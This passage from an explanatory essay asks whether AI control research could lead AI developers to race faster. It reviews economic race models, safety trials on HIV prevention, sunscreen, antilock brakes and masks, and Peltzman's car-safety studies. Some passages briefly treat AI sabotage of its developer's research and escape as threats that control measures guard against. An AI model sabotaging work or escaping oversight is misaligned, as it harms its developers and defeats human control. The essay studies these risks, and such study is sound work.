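Compensation may be only partial here because extra research adds little speed. Halving the research share would delay the end of the period by only about four months, so raising the share can't bring it forward by much. In the simple race, by contrast, developers could turn safety into effort without limit. The companies in Gan's model also cannot choose how much safety research to do. Still, his finding of partial compensation is closer than full compensation to what researchers usually find with other safety measures.

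### More companies and cheaper computing power

In the simple race, adding a third developer cuts the chance of survival from 37% to 14%. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that adding competitors increases the danger. In their model, firms with limited resources compete to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Firms can't use the same resources for both speed and safety. When the same total resources are divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a greater risk of doom.

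Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though each expects to lose from AGI on average. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris summary (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result for a race to deploy first. If a catastrophe would harm everyone equally, that harm doesn't affect each firm's choice between deploying first and letting a rival do so.

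Firms in this position have already decided to deploy despite the danger, so a new safeguard is unlikely to change whether they deploy, though it might change how fast. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the loss to society from racing shrinks as safety research nears completion, so safety work can be most valuable in the races that look most hopeless.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving firms more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical number of firms. With few competitors, extra resources may improve safety, because each firm can devote more to safety as well as to speed.

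Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, asked the related question of what happens when computing power gets cheaper. Their developers buy it and divide it between performance and safety. As in the simple race, a developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. For each developer, they define *s* as the odds of not causing a disaster, and let performance *p* and safety depend on computing power as follows:

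*p* = *B* × (computing power for performance)^β

*s* = *A* × (computing power for safety)^α × *p*^(−θ)

Here α and β measure how much safety and performance improve with more computing power (they are unrelated to Fudenberg and Koh's α and β), and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. Doubling a developer's computing power for both safety and performance multiplies *s* by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, the odds of avoiding disaster fall by about 16% when θ = 1.5 and rise by about 19% when θ = 0.5.

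Jensen and colleagues solved the race numerically and found the same dividing line when identical developers choose their own spending. Cheaper computing power makes disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller. So if controlling a system gets much harder as it becomes more capable, cheaper computing power raises the risk of disaster even when developers spend part of the savings on safety.

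Subsidizing computing power for only one developer can also either raise or lower the risk of disaster. A large enough subsidy puts that developer so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety, and the risk falls almost to zero. A small subsidy can raise the risk, even if the developer is somewhat more worried about safety than its rivals, so helping the more responsible developer is not a reliable policy.

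### When only cautious companies adopt safeguards

Most of these models assume that every developer benefits from a safety advance. But if a safeguard is costly and voluntary, perhaps only cautious companies will use it. Those companies would then slow down while careless ones would not. Because better AI systems attract investment and speed up further research, a small difference in speed could become a large lead for the careless companies. Safety research would then have put a more reckless company in the lead, even though no company had become less careful. Under risk compensation, by contrast, the companies that use a safeguard speed up.

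Suppose a cautious company and a careless one are equally likely to win. The chance of disaster is 10% if the cautious company wins and 30% if the careless one does, which makes 20% overall. A new safeguard would cut the cautious company's risk to 5%, but using it would slow the company down. Total risk falls as long as the cautious company still has more than a 40% chance of winning. If its chance drops to 35%, total risk rises to about 21%. A careless company might also cause a disaster without winning, in which case a win by the cautious company would protect people less than this calculation assumes.

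The argument depends on safeguards being slow or expensive enough to change who wins. Caution can lose a company business, as when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that its models would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. But that dispute was about how customers could use the models, so it is weak evidence on whether monitoring models slows a company down.

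The problem is smaller if the safeguard is easy to adopt. If using it reduced the cautious company's chance of winning only from 50% to 48%, total risk would fall to 18%. If it were so easy to adopt that the careless company used it too, and halved its own risk to 15%, the total would fall to 10%. However, the puzzle that opens the safety-performance tradeoff model also involves an easily adopted method that everyone has. Once both companies have the safeguard, each can use it to go faster, so making safeguards easy to adopt may replace uneven adoption with risk compensation.

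Developers may not adopt a safety measure even if it barely reduces usefulness. Redwood Research thinks the loss of usefulness is an important predictor of whether a measure is politically feasible, but might not be the main one. Some companies have left out available internal safeguards, so a rule requiring measures that barely reduce usefulness could still make a difference.

### Rules that bind every developer

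A speed limit that applies to all developers deals with both uneven adoption and compensation. In the simple race with two developers and *S* = 1, each puts in an effort of 0.5 and expects a payoff of 0.18. If a rule made both halve their effort, survival would rise from 37% to 61% and each would expect 0.30. Neither would halve its effort alone if it expected the other to stay at 0.5, because its own payoff would fall to 0.16. This may be why companies sometimes ask for regulation. UChicago Harris quotes Bueno de Mesquita as saying that such calls need not come from public-minded restraint, since common rules relieve the pressure to keep up with rivals.

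One developer's restraint can still slow others down if they believe it will last. If the first developer in the example commits publicly to an effort of 0.25, the second does best by slowing to about 0.39, because racing further ahead of a slow rival gains it less. Both are better off than in the original race, with payoffs of 0.21 and 0.32. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that a credible commitment to go slowly can make competitors slow down. They also see a case for a public AI project that puts safety first, partly because it could encourage private firms to be more careful.

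In Gan's model, coordination lowers the risk more than one company slowing down alone. When all three companies choose the pace that is best for them jointly, the 18-month period lengthens to 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%. If only one adopts that pace, the other two cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance falls only to 57%. A common rule that could delay AI by at most 12 months would lower it to 47%.

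Safety requirements without a speed limit reduce risk less in his model. If every company had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, they would race harder with the rest, but the chance of catastrophe would still fall to 54%. With the same safety spending and a jointly chosen pace, the chance would be 4%. Gan therefore expects the White House accord, which includes audits but no speed limit, to reduce risk somewhat without slowing the race. He notes that competition law might prevent companies from agreeing on a common pace themselves.

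### Sharing knowledge in exchange for restraint

States have no government above them to enforce a common rule. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled a bargain in which the leader in a technology race shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous kind of technology. The laggard gets useful technology without repeating the leader's mistakes, and the leader faces less competition.

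Simply paying the laggard to stay out of the race would often fail. Once the leader was far enough ahead, the laggard could no longer threaten to rejoin, so the leader would have no reason to keep paying. The laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its promise. When the rewards for winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the developers is neither too large nor too small. It can also hold despite some uncertainty about whether each side is complying.

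Stafford and Trager's historical comparison is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states get help with civilian nuclear power in return for not seeking nuclear weapons. About 40 countries could build such weapons, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that military alliances also contributed to this restraint, and that critics think civilian help has sometimes spread weapons technology.

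The bargain could make it safer to share control methods. Stafford and colleagues warn that giving a rival small safety advances may encourage it to deploy sooner. If the rival has to accept limits on deployment in return, it can't use the whole advance to go faster. Gan finds that publishing capability research could also slow a race. If every company published all its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would settle at the pace they would have chosen together. He stresses that real publication would fall short of this because companies would delay it and keep some work private, and what they did publish would also inform foreign rivals.

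### Weak rules on one part of the supply chain

A rule can backfire if it covers only some of the companies that contribute to a product. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that makes a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The model-maker invests in safety first, the specialist can add more, and they share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both.

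Invented numbers can illustrate their simplest version, in which revenue depends only on safety. Each unit of safety in the final product earns 4, which the two companies split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 1 unit, because any more would cost more than the 2 per unit it would earn. The final product then has 2 units of safety, and each company makes a profit of 2 × 2 − 1² = 3.

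If the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 1.8, which it already exceeds, the rule lowers safety. The model-maker can now spend nothing on safety and leave all the safety work to the specialist. The specialist still makes a small profit by complying, so it does, but it raises safety only to 1.8.

| Minimum for model-maker | Minimum for final product | Final safety | Model-maker's profit | Specialist's profit |
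|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 2.0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| none | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.60 | 0.36 |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

The last row shows that stricter rules on both companies can raise safety and profits together. The safety each company adds also benefits the other, but without a rule neither takes that into account. Laufer and colleagues find the backfiring effect in a wide range of settings, including ones where revenue also depends on the product's performance and the two companies bargain over how to split the revenue.

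In this model, safety increases sales, but protection against rare catastrophes often doesn't. The AI developer must also be able to rely on the specialist to add the safety measures it leaves out. A business that rents an AI system could add its own monitoring, but it probably couldn't stop the system from sabotaging research inside the company that built it. A rule covering only the AI that customers use would not reduce that danger.

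## Randomised trials and laboratory experiments

The models of racing developers give results ranging from partial to more-than-full compensation, mostly because they are based on different assumptions about how people respond when danger falls. Experiments can observe that response. Researchers give protection to some people at random, then compare their behaviour with that of people who didn't get it. Random assignment should make the two groups otherwise alike, so a difference in behaviour is probably a response to being protected.

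### Blinded and open trials

People can compensate only for protection they notice, and standard medical trials try to hide who has it. Some participants take a drug and others take a dummy pill that looks the same, and neither they nor their doctors know who is taking which. If thinking they might be protected makes people careless, it makes both groups equally careless, so the comparison shows only what the drug does to the body. McCormack, Dunn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)* that researchers testing HIV drugs used dummy pills partly to keep risk compensation out of their results.

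In an open trial, participants know whether they have the protection being tested. One practical design gives it to half the participants at once and to the rest after a delay, so everyone eventually gets it. While the second group waits, the difference between the groups combines the direct effect of the protection with any change in behaviour.

Suppose a drug removes 80% of the risk from each exposure to an infection, and people who know they are taking it expose themselves twice as often. A blinded trial would find 80% fewer infections, which is the effect of the drug alone. An open trial would find 60% fewer, because 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and this is the reduction to expect if doctors prescribed the drug. Company leaders know which safeguards they have installed, so an open trial is the closer analogy to AI control.

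### Preventive HIV medication

Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is medication that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. Placebo-controlled trials had shown that PrEP worked, but according to *Electronic health records to capture primary outcome measures*, there was still concern that people who knew they were taking it would have riskier sex and cancel the benefit.

PROUD was the first open randomised trial to test this. Between 2012 and 2014 it enrolled 544 men who have sex with men at 13 sexual health clinics in England. All had recently had anal sex without a condom and expected to do so again. Of these, 275 were randomly assigned to start taking PrEP, a daily pill, immediately and 269 to wait a year. The organisers planned it as a pilot for a trial of 5,000 people, but so many men in the waiting group caught HIV that, according to *Acceptability of an open-label wait-listed trial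 design*, the pilot met the aims of the full trial. In October 2014 the steering committee recommended offering PrEP to all participants.

By then 3 men in the immediate group had caught HIV, against 20 in the waiting group, a reduction of 86% (90% confidence interval 64% to 96%). None of the three seems to have caught HIV while taking the pills. One was probably infected before he started, and the other two had apparently stopped.

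Some men may well have taken more risks. After a year, 21% of the immediate group reported receptive anal sex without a condom with ten or more partners in the previous 90 days, compared with 12% of the waiting group. The total number of partners did not differ significantly. These figures cover only the 406 men who returned the one-year questionnaire. Too few men completed their monthly questionnaires and diaries for McCormack and colleagues to follow changes over time.

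Rates of other sexually transmitted infections are a useful check because they don't depend on self-reports. In the immediate group, 57% had at least one bacterial infection during the trial, against 50% in the waiting group. However, men collecting pills came to the clinic more often, so staff tested them more often, an average of 4.2 times against 3.6. After adjusting for this, McCormack and colleagues found no significant difference. For rectal gonorrhoea and chlamydia, the best sign of receptive sex without a condom, the adjusted odds were the same in both groups. The confidence interval ran from 28% lower to 38% higher, so a moderate increase is possible.

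PROUD's 86% reduction in infections already includes the effect of any risk compensation. With pills that blocked 95% of infections per exposure, for example, infections would still have fallen by 86% if the men's exposure had risen 2.8-fold. We can't tell from the trial whether that happened. Risk-taking may have increased even though PROUD's reduction was larger than those in earlier placebo-controlled trials. People may take pills more reliably when they know the pills are real, and the added protection could have offset some extra risk-taking.

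PrEP does not prevent infections such as gonorrhoea, so any extra exposure to them causes harm with no offsetting benefit, and some of that harm falls on partners. A 2018 meta-analysis by Traeger and colleagues pooled open studies of PrEP, most of which had no randomised comparison group. PrEP use was associated with 59% higher odds of rectal chlamydia and 24% higher odds of any sexually transmitted infection, although the second estimate narrowly missed statistical significance. Most of the studies also found an increase in sex without condoms. More frequent testing could explain part of the rise in diagnoses, as it did in PROUD. The evidence fits a real change in behaviour that left most of the protection against HIV intact but may have increased other infections. AI control could have a similar side effect. It guards against sabotage and escape by an AI system, but if it leads to wider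 use, it could increase dangers it does not address, such as the concentration of power that worries Dai.

The HIV results were similar over a longer follow-up. White, Dunn and colleagues reported in *Long-term follow-up of PROUD* that participants' exposure to HIV stayed high and that PrEP remained effective.

PROUD may understate how much other people would compensate, because it enrolled only men who were already having sex without condoms. The group waiting for PrEP caught HIV at about seven times the estimated national rate for men who have sex with men attending sexual health clinics. Fear of HIV was not restraining these men much, so PrEP could do little to reduce that restraint. Someone who had always used condoms because of that fear might have changed more. The same distinction matters in the dispute over whether AI developers face a binding safety constraint. Control research might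 change the behaviour of a company that has shelved a system out of caution more than that of a company that would deploy an untrusted system anyway.

The men who received PrEP also gave up one precaution, with little harm. Doctors prescribed the waiting group 174 courses of emergency treatment for possible exposure to HIV, but prescribed the immediate group only 14. Someone who takes a preventive pill every day needs emergency treatment less, so dropping a precaution is not always a sign of carelessness.

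### Sunscreen

Sunscreen trials show that people can compensate even when nobody tells them how well protected they are. In the summer of 1997, researchers gave 87 French and Swiss people aged 18 to 24 a sunscreen with a protection factor of either 10 or 30. The participants didn't know which they had, and thought the study was about moles. Over holidays of about 20 days, those with the stronger sunscreen spent an average of 72.6 hours in the sun, against 58.2 hours for the others. The two groups got sunburnt about equally often.

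Autier, Doré and colleagues (2000), in *Sunscreen use and intentional exposure to ultraviolet A and B radiation*, repeated the trial the next summer with 58 people, most of whom carried a device that measured ultraviolet light. The median time spent sunbathing was 3.0 hours a day with factor 30 and 2.4 hours with factor 10. This difference was just short of statistical significance, but it was significant, at 33 minutes, after adjustment for skin type, sunburn and the amount of sunscreen used. Eighteen of the 29 people in the factor 30 group got sunburnt at least once, compared with 17 of 29 in the factor 10 group.

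Since the labels were hidden, the participants were most likely responding to the sun's effect on their skin. On the first two days of sunbathing, both groups started at the same time of day. After that, people with factor 30 began earlier and those with factor 10 began later, when the sun was weaker. The extra sunbathing was also concentrated among people who never burned, who sunbathed for a median of 3.0 hours a day with factor 30 and 2.1 with factor 10. Among people who burned at least twice, the median was 3.0 hours in both groups. Autier and colleagues concluded that not getting sunburnt encourages people to stay out longer.

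A blinded trial can therefore hide compensation that depends on what people are told, but not compensation that depends on what they experience. Sunscreen, for example, delays the sunburn that warns people to get out of the sun. Similarly, if a safeguard prevents most of an AI system's visible misbehaviour, staff may give the system more freedom because nothing has gone wrong lately, even if they have never checked how well the safeguard works. Kulveit fears that control will remove the small accidents that make people cautious.

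Longer sunbathing alone can't explain the similar rates of sunburn, even though they look like full compensation. Factor 30 should let through a third as much burning radiation as factor 10, so it would take three times as much exposure to cancel the benefit, and sunbathing time rose by only a quarter. Sunbathing closer to midday may explain part of the gap. People also put on much less sunscreen than laboratories use to measure protection factors, so the real difference in protection was probably smaller than the labelled one. The 1998 trial had only 29 people in each group and could easily have missed a moderate fall in sunburn.

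A larger trial found no such effect. *Randomized controlled trial testing the impact of high-protection sunscreens on sun-exposure behavior* (2005) followed 367 people on week-long holidays at four French seaside resorts. It separated the protection itself from what people believed about it, by giving them one of three sunscreens:

- factor 40 labelled "high protection"
- factor 40 labelled "basic protection"
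- factor 12 labelled "basic protection"

The researchers left out the fourth combination, a weak sunscreen labelled as strong, for ethical reasons. People with factor 40 sunbathed for 12.9 hours over the week, compared with 14.6 hours for those with factor 12. Fewer people in the factor 40 group got sunburnt (14% compared with 24%), and the label made no difference. The factor 40 group used much less sunscreen, a median of 30 grams compared with 109, which could be another kind of compensation, but they were still better protected overall.

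The trials' results may differ because of who took part. Autier and colleagues studied young people, while the French trial covered adults of all ages. Young people who want to spend as long as possible in the sun have more reason to use extra protection to stay out longer than a family that leaves the beach for lunch. In Trammell's terms, the family may already be near the limit of how much sun it wants, so stronger sunscreen makes it safer without leading it to stay out longer.

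### Antilock brakes

Antilock brakes stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer. Drivers know whether their car has these brakes and can use the advantage to drive faster or brake later. The brakes performed very well on test tracks, and one analysis of past crashes predicted that fitting them to every car in Germany could prevent 10% to 15% of severe crashes.

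*Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes a trial in Munich that tested the theory of risk homeostasis. The theory predicts that antilock brakes will do no lasting good because they don't change how much risk drivers accept. The researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without antilock brakes and collected accident data from 1981 to 1983. They found no overall difference in crash rates, though the types of crash differed. In 1985 and 1986 they also studied acceleration, driving behaviour and attitudes. They identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating what the brakes could do in some conditions.

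This is one of the few randomised trials to suggest full compensation. Its setting is also closer than most to a company's, because taxi drivers can earn more by finishing each trip sooner. But a similar number of crashes doesn't prove that drivers have a fixed willingness to take risks. The brakes might have prevented some crashes and caused others for reasons unrelated to that willingness.

American crash data at first seemed to support the Munich result. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, reported that an increase in single-vehicle crashes almost cancelled the advantage of antilock brakes. Some researchers suspected that people drove cars with these brakes faster, and the agency set up an experiment to observe drivers without their knowledge. Kahane and Dang (2009), in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, analysed crashes from 1995 to 2007 and still had no convincing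 explanation for the increase in cars running off the road.

| Type of crash (passenger cars) | Change with antilock brakes |
|---|---|
| All fatal crashes | 1% fewer (not significant) |
| Fatal, running off the road | 9% more |
| Fatal, hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | 13% fewer |
| All crashes, including non-fatal | 6% fewer |
| Collisions with other vehicles on wet, snowy or icy roads, where the driver was at fault | 37% fewer |

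The trend in off-road crashes is some evidence against compensation as the main cause. In the early 1990s, cars with antilock brakes had about 28% more fatal crashes of this kind. If drivers had been learning to exploit the brakes, the excess should have grown, but it shrank to 9% in the later data. In between, safety campaigns taught drivers to keep their foot on the pedal instead of letting up. Kahane and Dang note that many early drivers didn't know how to use the brakes correctly, so misuse may explain part of the early increase. But misuse would not explain why the taxi drivers felt safer and paid less attention.

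Electronic stability control, which helps prevent skidding, produced much larger benefits than antilock brakes. Kahane and Dang cite an estimate that adding it to vehicles with antilock brakes reduced fatal crashes by 14% for cars and 28% for light trucks and vans. NHTSA points out that drivers are often unaware that it has activated. That fits with people compensating less for protection they don't notice. However, the two systems prevent different kinds of crash, so comparing them can't show how much awareness matters.

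### Bicycle helmets and face masks

A laboratory experiment suggested that wearing protective gear might make people take more risks, even ones the gear doesn't protect against. Tim Gamble and Ian Walker, psychologists at the University of Bath, published *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking in Adults* in 2016. They had 80 people wear an eye-tracking device mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap, and said they were testing the device. Participants then pumped up balloons on a computer screen, earning more with each pump but nothing if the balloon burst. On average, those wearing the helmet took more risks and scored higher on a questionnaire about seeking thrills.

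Critics objected that this was not risk compensation, since a helmet can't protect anyone from a burst balloon on a screen. The helmet might instead have made people think of danger or adventure. Schmidt and colleagues (2019) tried something similar with a different gambling game while recording brain activity, and did not find that helmet wearers took more risks overall. Helmet wearers did respond less to how risky the options were, and they showed brain activity that the researchers interpreted as a sign of weaker self-control. Both experiments are small, they use different games, and neither shows that cyclists with helmets ride more dangerously.

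Field experiments on face masks measured something closer to the real danger. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Seres and colleagues (2021) had an experimenter join queues outside shops in Berlin, with or without a mask, and measured how far away the next person stood. In 300 observations, people stood further away when the experimenter wore a mask. A separate survey suggested that they did so because they thought someone in a mask would want more distance. The experiment measured only how people responded to someone else's mask, so it could not show whether people become less careful when they wear one themselves.

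Abaluck and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger trial that also covered the wearers, promoting masks in randomly chosen villages in Bangladesh. The share of people wearing masks properly rose from 13% to 42%, and the share keeping their distance also rose, from 24% to 29%. The promotion may have reminded villagers of the disease and so made them more careful in general. By contrast, *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* found that masks brought people nearer to each other, though this offset at most part of the masks' protection. Yan and colleagues found that Americans under mask orders spent less time at home. The response to masks seems to depend on what people take a mask to mean. A visible safeguard can suggest that the danger has passed or that it is serious, and people could read a company's announcement of new AI safeguards either way.

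### An experiment on racing

Unlike these trials, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) put people in competition with each other. Online volunteers played in pairs as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5, and Unsafe also earned more in that round. The race had a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth onward, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, or the two split the prize if they tied.

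Unsafe choices put only the player who made them at risk. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk that Fernández Domingos and Han set at 60% for some pairs and 90% for others. For example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% or 45% chance of a setback.

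The study had two preregistered predictions: that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90%, and that people's attitudes to risk would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The results supported neither. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their choices in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices in the race. The main analysis covered 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

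Fernández Domingos and Han added a third group, with a maximum risk of only 10%, after seeing the first results. These players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other groups was statistically significant in a direct comparison but not in the models that adjusted for players' backgrounds. That matters because about 69% of the third group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the group with a 60% maximum risk, and the third group played months later.

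The rules of the game help explain why risk mattered so little. The table shows what a player would earn on average in a nine-round race.

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
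| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

A single Unsafe choice against a safe rival wins the whole prize at little risk, whether the maximum risk is 60% or 90%. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, a player who stays safe loses the race and earns almost nothing. But the risk from choosing Unsafe throughout reduced expected earnings far more at 90% than at 60%. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies and found that players who responded perfectly to the incentives would have chosen Unsafe throughout at 60% and Safe throughout at 90%, but real players behaved almost identically in the two groups.

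The remaining findings are exploratory, because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after the predictions failed. The clearest is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had just done so. In the main models, which compare players who had just chosen Safe and were in similar positions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others. In a model that allows for differences between pairs, the odds were only about a third higher, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

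The evidence for an effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe next than those who were ahead. The difference was barely significant in one model (p = 0.048) and not significant in another that left out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). Simpler models that averaged over all situations did not show this pattern, and if anything, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, perhaps because choosing Unsafe had put them ahead. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later.

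### Weak compensation and strong racing

Cutting the maximum risk from 90% to 60% resembles a safeguard that removes a third of the danger from each Unsafe choice. Players did not compensate by choosing Unsafe more often at 60%, so nearly all of the safety gain remained. A player with average habits who won or tied would have had about a 51% chance of a setback at the 90% maximum and 33% at the 60% maximum. The experiment could have missed a small increase in Unsafe choices, but even an increase of five percentage points would have cancelled less than a fifth of the gain.

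The 10% group may have compensated a little. Each Unsafe choice was five sixths less dangerous for its players than for the 60% group, and they chose Unsafe about 15% more often. Even if the lower danger caused all of that increase, the extra Unsafe choices cancelled only about 3% of the safety gain.

Players who barely respond to danger won't take many more risks when a safeguard reduces it, but they also won't hold back much when the danger is high. More than half of the choices were Unsafe even when a player who always chose Unsafe would have had a 90% chance of losing everything after a win. If AI companies behaved like this, Dai's first premise would be false, because leaders would deploy despite a danger they could see. Control research would then reduce risk, but the race would still be dangerous.

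One company's response to a safeguard could spread to its rivals. The experiment is only weak evidence of this, because players' choices depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race, and Fernández Domingos and Han caution against reading the pattern as cause and effect. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much competition contributed to Unsafe play. Some people might have chosen Unsafe just as often when playing alone, because it paid more in every round.

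### From individuals to companies

In all these experiments, people who took more risks could be harmed themselves. An AI company can leave most of the harm to others, so it may be more willing than a sunbather to respond to a safety gain by taking more risk. The PrEP studies come closest to including harm to others, because infections can spread to partners, but researchers mainly measured outcomes for the men taking the pills.

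Companies also make decisions differently from individuals. A sunbather can notice over a few days that she isn't burning and stay out longer. An AI company may have safety staff who test a safeguard and executives who weigh their findings against the cost of delay. This process might catch a false sense of security that an individual would miss. But executives might also treat a good test result as permission to deploy, which would make the company's response to a safeguard larger and more deliberate than a taxi driver's.

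The stakes and the timescale also differ. Players in the race experiment could earn a bonus of at most £5 and finished in about 20 minutes. PROUD compared its groups for up to about a year, which is long enough for sexual habits to change but perhaps too short for a community's norms to shift.

There are too few leading AI companies to assign safeguards to them at random, but one company could use PROUD's design on its own teams. It could give a new monitoring system to randomly chosen teams immediately and to the others six months later, then compare how much autonomy the two groups gave their AI systems during those six months. That would show whether better monitoring makes staff more willing to rely on a system they don't trust, but not whether the company would release its next model sooner, because the company makes that decision once for all its teams.

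## What followed safety laws, vehicle equipment and public health programmes

Governments rarely assign new laws or vaccines at random, but they often introduce them in some places before others, or only for people of a certain age. Researchers can then compare people who received the measure with similar people who did not. They call this a natural experiment.

Suppose road deaths fall from 100 a year to 85 in a state that passes a seat belt law, and from 100 to 95 in a similar state that doesn't. The fall in the second state suggests that deaths in the first would have fallen by 5 without the law, so the law probably prevented 10 deaths, not 15. This assumes that deaths in the two states would otherwise have changed by the same amount. If the first state also lowered its speed limit that year, or passed the law after an unusually bad year, the comparison would overstate the law's effect.

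### Why crash records can hide compensation

Much research on car safety relies on police reports of crashes. Maheshri and Winston argue in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (2026) that this method cannot properly detect risk compensation. A driver's chance of dying is the chance of crashing multiplied by the chance of dying in the crash, and police reports cover only people who crashed.

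For example, suppose an airbag halves the chance of death in a crash, but drivers who have one go faster and crash 50% more often. A study of crash reports would find that airbags cut deaths by 50%, but deaths would have fallen by only 25%, because 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. Crash tests have the same weakness, because they can't show whether people drive faster when they wear a seat belt.

Maheshri and Winston prefer studies that compare total deaths across states and years, because the totals include the effect of anything drivers did in response to a safety measure. But state totals rarely show which drivers changed their behaviour. A researcher might learn that a law saved lives but not whether it made teenagers drive worse.

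### Peltzman's study of American car-safety rules

In 1966 the United States began to require seat belts and other safety devices in all new cars. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20% higher without these devices. Sam Peltzman suspected that drivers had responded by driving less carefully, and he published a test of this idea in 1975.

Peltzman used equations relating past death rates to economic conditions and other factors to estimate what the death rate would have been without the regulations. The estimate was almost the same as the actual rate. Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the result he was most confident in, that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate". He concluded that drivers' responses, together with safety improvements that people would have wanted without any rules, had almost completely offset the devices' effect.

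A fairly small change in driving could have cancelled the devices' benefit. If deaths would be 20% higher without the devices, the devices remove about a sixth of the risk. The break-even formula then gives 1/(1 − 1/6) = 1.2, so driving 20% more dangerously would be enough.

Pedestrian deaths provided the most direct evidence of a change in driving. A seat belt cannot protect someone on foot, so if new safety devices lead to more pedestrian deaths, drivers must be taking more risks. Peltzman's data over time suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents. He did not find this pattern when he compared places instead of years. His monograph *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, published later in 1975, was more cautious and described the evidence as broadly consistent with "some increase in driver risk-taking".

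Peltzman thought of drivers as choosing between safety and what he called driving intensity, which includes speed and thrills. LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a chapter for economics students, turns this into a small model. Let *R* be the probability of an accident and *S* the safety of the car. Driving intensity is *S* × *R*, so a safer car lets the driver go faster at the same risk. The driver chooses *R* to maximise

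(1 − *R*) × *S* × *R*.

This is highest at *R* = 0.5, whatever the value of *S*. (The chapter uses an unrealistically high risk to make its graphs easier to read.) With *S* = 1, intensity is 0.5. If *S* doubles and the driver keeps the same intensity, risk falls to 25%, as an engineer would predict. But the driver does better by doubling intensity to 1, which brings risk back to 50%.

Compensation is full because the chosen formula multiplies the whole expression by *S*, so *S* cannot affect which *R* is best. Trammell's developer compensates fully for the same reason when *k* is zero. If heavy traffic kept intensity at 0.5, doubling *S* would halve the risk. The chapter therefore treats the size of the response as an empirical question.

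### The case against Peltzman's result

*Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (1976) objected that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important ones. It reconstructed his equations and found them too unstable to predict what would have happened without the rules. Peltzman's conclusions about young drivers also did not match their accident records.

Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, disputed Peltzman's evidence on people outside cars. Peltzman's argument depends on drivers of regulated cars endangering others more, but his death totals combined different kinds of vehicle and victim. When Robertson accounted for whether deaths involved cars or motorcycles, and removed some doubtful measures, the same model indicated that regulation had reduced deaths. He found no sign of riskier driving in the regulated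 cars.

Later researchers mostly agreed that the rules had worked, though not on whether drivers had responded at all:

- Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some extra risk-taking over time, but the devices' direct benefit was much larger.
- Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, showed that reasonable changes to Peltzman's model altered its result. Their own analysis suggested that the standards had saved tens of thousands of lives during the 1970s.
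- Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, estimated the basic model again with better data and found little or no compensation.

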